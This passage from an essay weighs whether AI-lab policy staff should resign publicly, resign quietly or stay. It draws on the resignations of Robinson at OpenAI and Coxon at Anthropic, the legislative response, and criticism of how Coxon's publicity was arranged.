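David Robinson, who left OpenAI around the start of October, had a job closer to policy. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's document on managing dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI kept training and deploying models while publishing warnings about them. OpenAI said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.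 It had paused some training that year.

If Robinson is right, his team's accurate reports may have made OpenAI look more careful than it was. J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knows and said that others should therefore take notice when Robinson decides that a problem can't be solved from inside. Matias is a friend of Robinson's, but his reasoning is sound, because outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person doesn't resign easily.

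### What Coxon's letter changed

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the thread "highly concerning".

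The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with much more. It says Cruz joined Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks. That claim comes from one outlet. The article appeared four days after Coxon's thread, so any such bill was probably under way before he resigned. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* says Cruz and Sanders had already been working on legislation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the day after the thread, but it can hardly have developed that position overnight. Coxon clearly drew legislators' attention to the issue, and he may have made some of them more willing to act. Congress had passed no such law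 by the end of November.

Coxon's warning spread partly by luck. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that researchers had issued similar warnings for years, and that this one spread because the attack on Hugging Face and other events had already worried people. Coxon also had support from colleagues who stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, confirmed some of Coxon's claims, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

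Critics soon asked whether the resignation was spontaneous. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, an article in a conservative outlet, Bolt (2026) pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for under two months and had once received a scholarship from a funder linked to Dustin Moskovitz. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears were heartfelt but described him as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe whose network helped orchestrate the publicity.

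The most damaging report came from the publication Pirate Wires, which found that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had said "Not at all" when asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. The email that Pirate Wires saw concerned an interview on 9 September, the day after the thread, so the firm may have become involved only after the thread had spread. Getting help from a publicist is fine, but if the report is accurate, his denial was misleading and gave people who disliked his message a reason to ignore it. Anyone planning a public resignation should disclose who is helping and who has funded them.

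People considering resignation shouldn't raise their expectations much because one resignation drew this much attention. Infobae counts at least 14 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, for various reasons, and hardly any drew comparable interest. The 3 units in the example could be the average of nine resignations that each do 1 unit of good and a tenth that does 21. Most people who resign would then achieve much less than the average, though it is still the right figure for someone who cares only about the expected result.

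### Tests she can apply

An employee can guard against the gradual compromises that Marginal Revolution describes by writing down, before she joins, what would make her leave. "If the company asks legislators to remove penalties for breaking its own safety plan" is specific enough for someone else to check, whereas "If the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague to help. Kalinowski's case shows why the wording matters, because OpenAI claimed to respect nearly the same limits that she thought it had not considered properly. A newcomer will get some limits wrong, so she should be free to change them as long as she records her reason and shows it to someone outside the company.

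Her record of objections is harder to explain away. Before each dispute she could write down what she wants and how likely she thinks she is to get it. If she believes she wins a quarter of important disputes but has lost eight in a row, then she is either unlucky or wrong about her influence. The chance of such a run, if she were right and the disputes were independent, is

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10.

When a policy employee weighs her influence to decide whether to resign, she should leave out changes that management had already decided on, and give less weight to a softened adjective than to a penalty kept in a bill. A new employee needs more time to judge her influence, since she may have had only one or two real disputes in her first year.

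She should also find out whether she may refuse to present a position. If she can avoid the meetings where her reputation would do the most harm, she might halve the cover she lends, from 1 unit to 0.5. Staying would then do 1.5 units a year, and she would need three more years of influence to justify it instead of six. But management may also listen to her less if she refuses. She should ask when somebody last refused and what happened to them, because if nobody has, the right may not exist in practice.

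The employee can ask an outside adviser to check all of this. The adviser shouldn't own shares in the company, hope to work there, or run a campaign that would benefit from her resignation. She can describe the pattern of her disputes to a friend without revealing confidential information, and she can tell a lawyer more. Zarkesh says he had hundreds of conversations with outsiders after he left and was surprised by how much his views shifted. A few such conversations each year might have the same effect on a current employee.

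A policy employee who fails the second test and can't refuse assignments should probably leave. Being told to make one argument she dislikes is a much weaker reason to resign, unless she would have to say something she believes is false.

### Leaving quietly

A quiet exit makes sense for someone who has lost confidence in her influence but has nothing new to tell the public. It keeps faith with colleagues and avoids accusations she can't prove. It also protects the contacts that make a policy specialist useful. Suppose that by leaving on good terms she could do 1.25 units of good a year outside, instead of 0.5, but nothing at the moment of leaving. She would do more good than by staying, however long she continued. She would also do more than by leaving publicly if she worked outside for more than

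3 / (1.25 − 0.5) = 4 years.

A policy employee can also decide to speak later, as Zarkesh did. Waiting gave him time to test his opinions and to credit Anthropic with what he thought it had done well, which makes his letter more persuasive. But she can't wait if a vote is coming soon.

The main problem with a policy employee resigning quietly is that legislators may go on believing what she told them. She could correct this without a public letter by contacting those who relied on her and saying which of her statements she no longer stands behind. She should get legal advice first, because her contract may restrict even private corrections. If she is free to make them, they would remove much of the cover she gave her employer, and they would not depend on press attention.

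### Staying

A policy employee has the strongest case for staying when she has recently changed something important, can refuse the worst assignments, and would probably be replaced by someone who cares less about safety. She may also be able to say in public what she would have said by resigning. Hubinger and Marks confirmed some of Coxon's most alarming claims while still working at Anthropic. But they were talking about the danger of AI, and a policy employee who contradicted her company on a bill would take a bigger risk.

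Marginal Revolution points out that government officials who stay can force their superiors to put orders in writing, request outside reviews and build coalitions that outlast political appointees. A policy employee at a company has fewer of these protections and usually no independent inspector to appeal to, but she can still ask for her instructions in writing and put her objection on file. That creates a record in case management later denies that anyone warned it, or a court or legislature asks what it knew.

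She should also set a date to reconsider, such as the end of the legislative session, and agree with her adviser beforehand on what must have changed by then.
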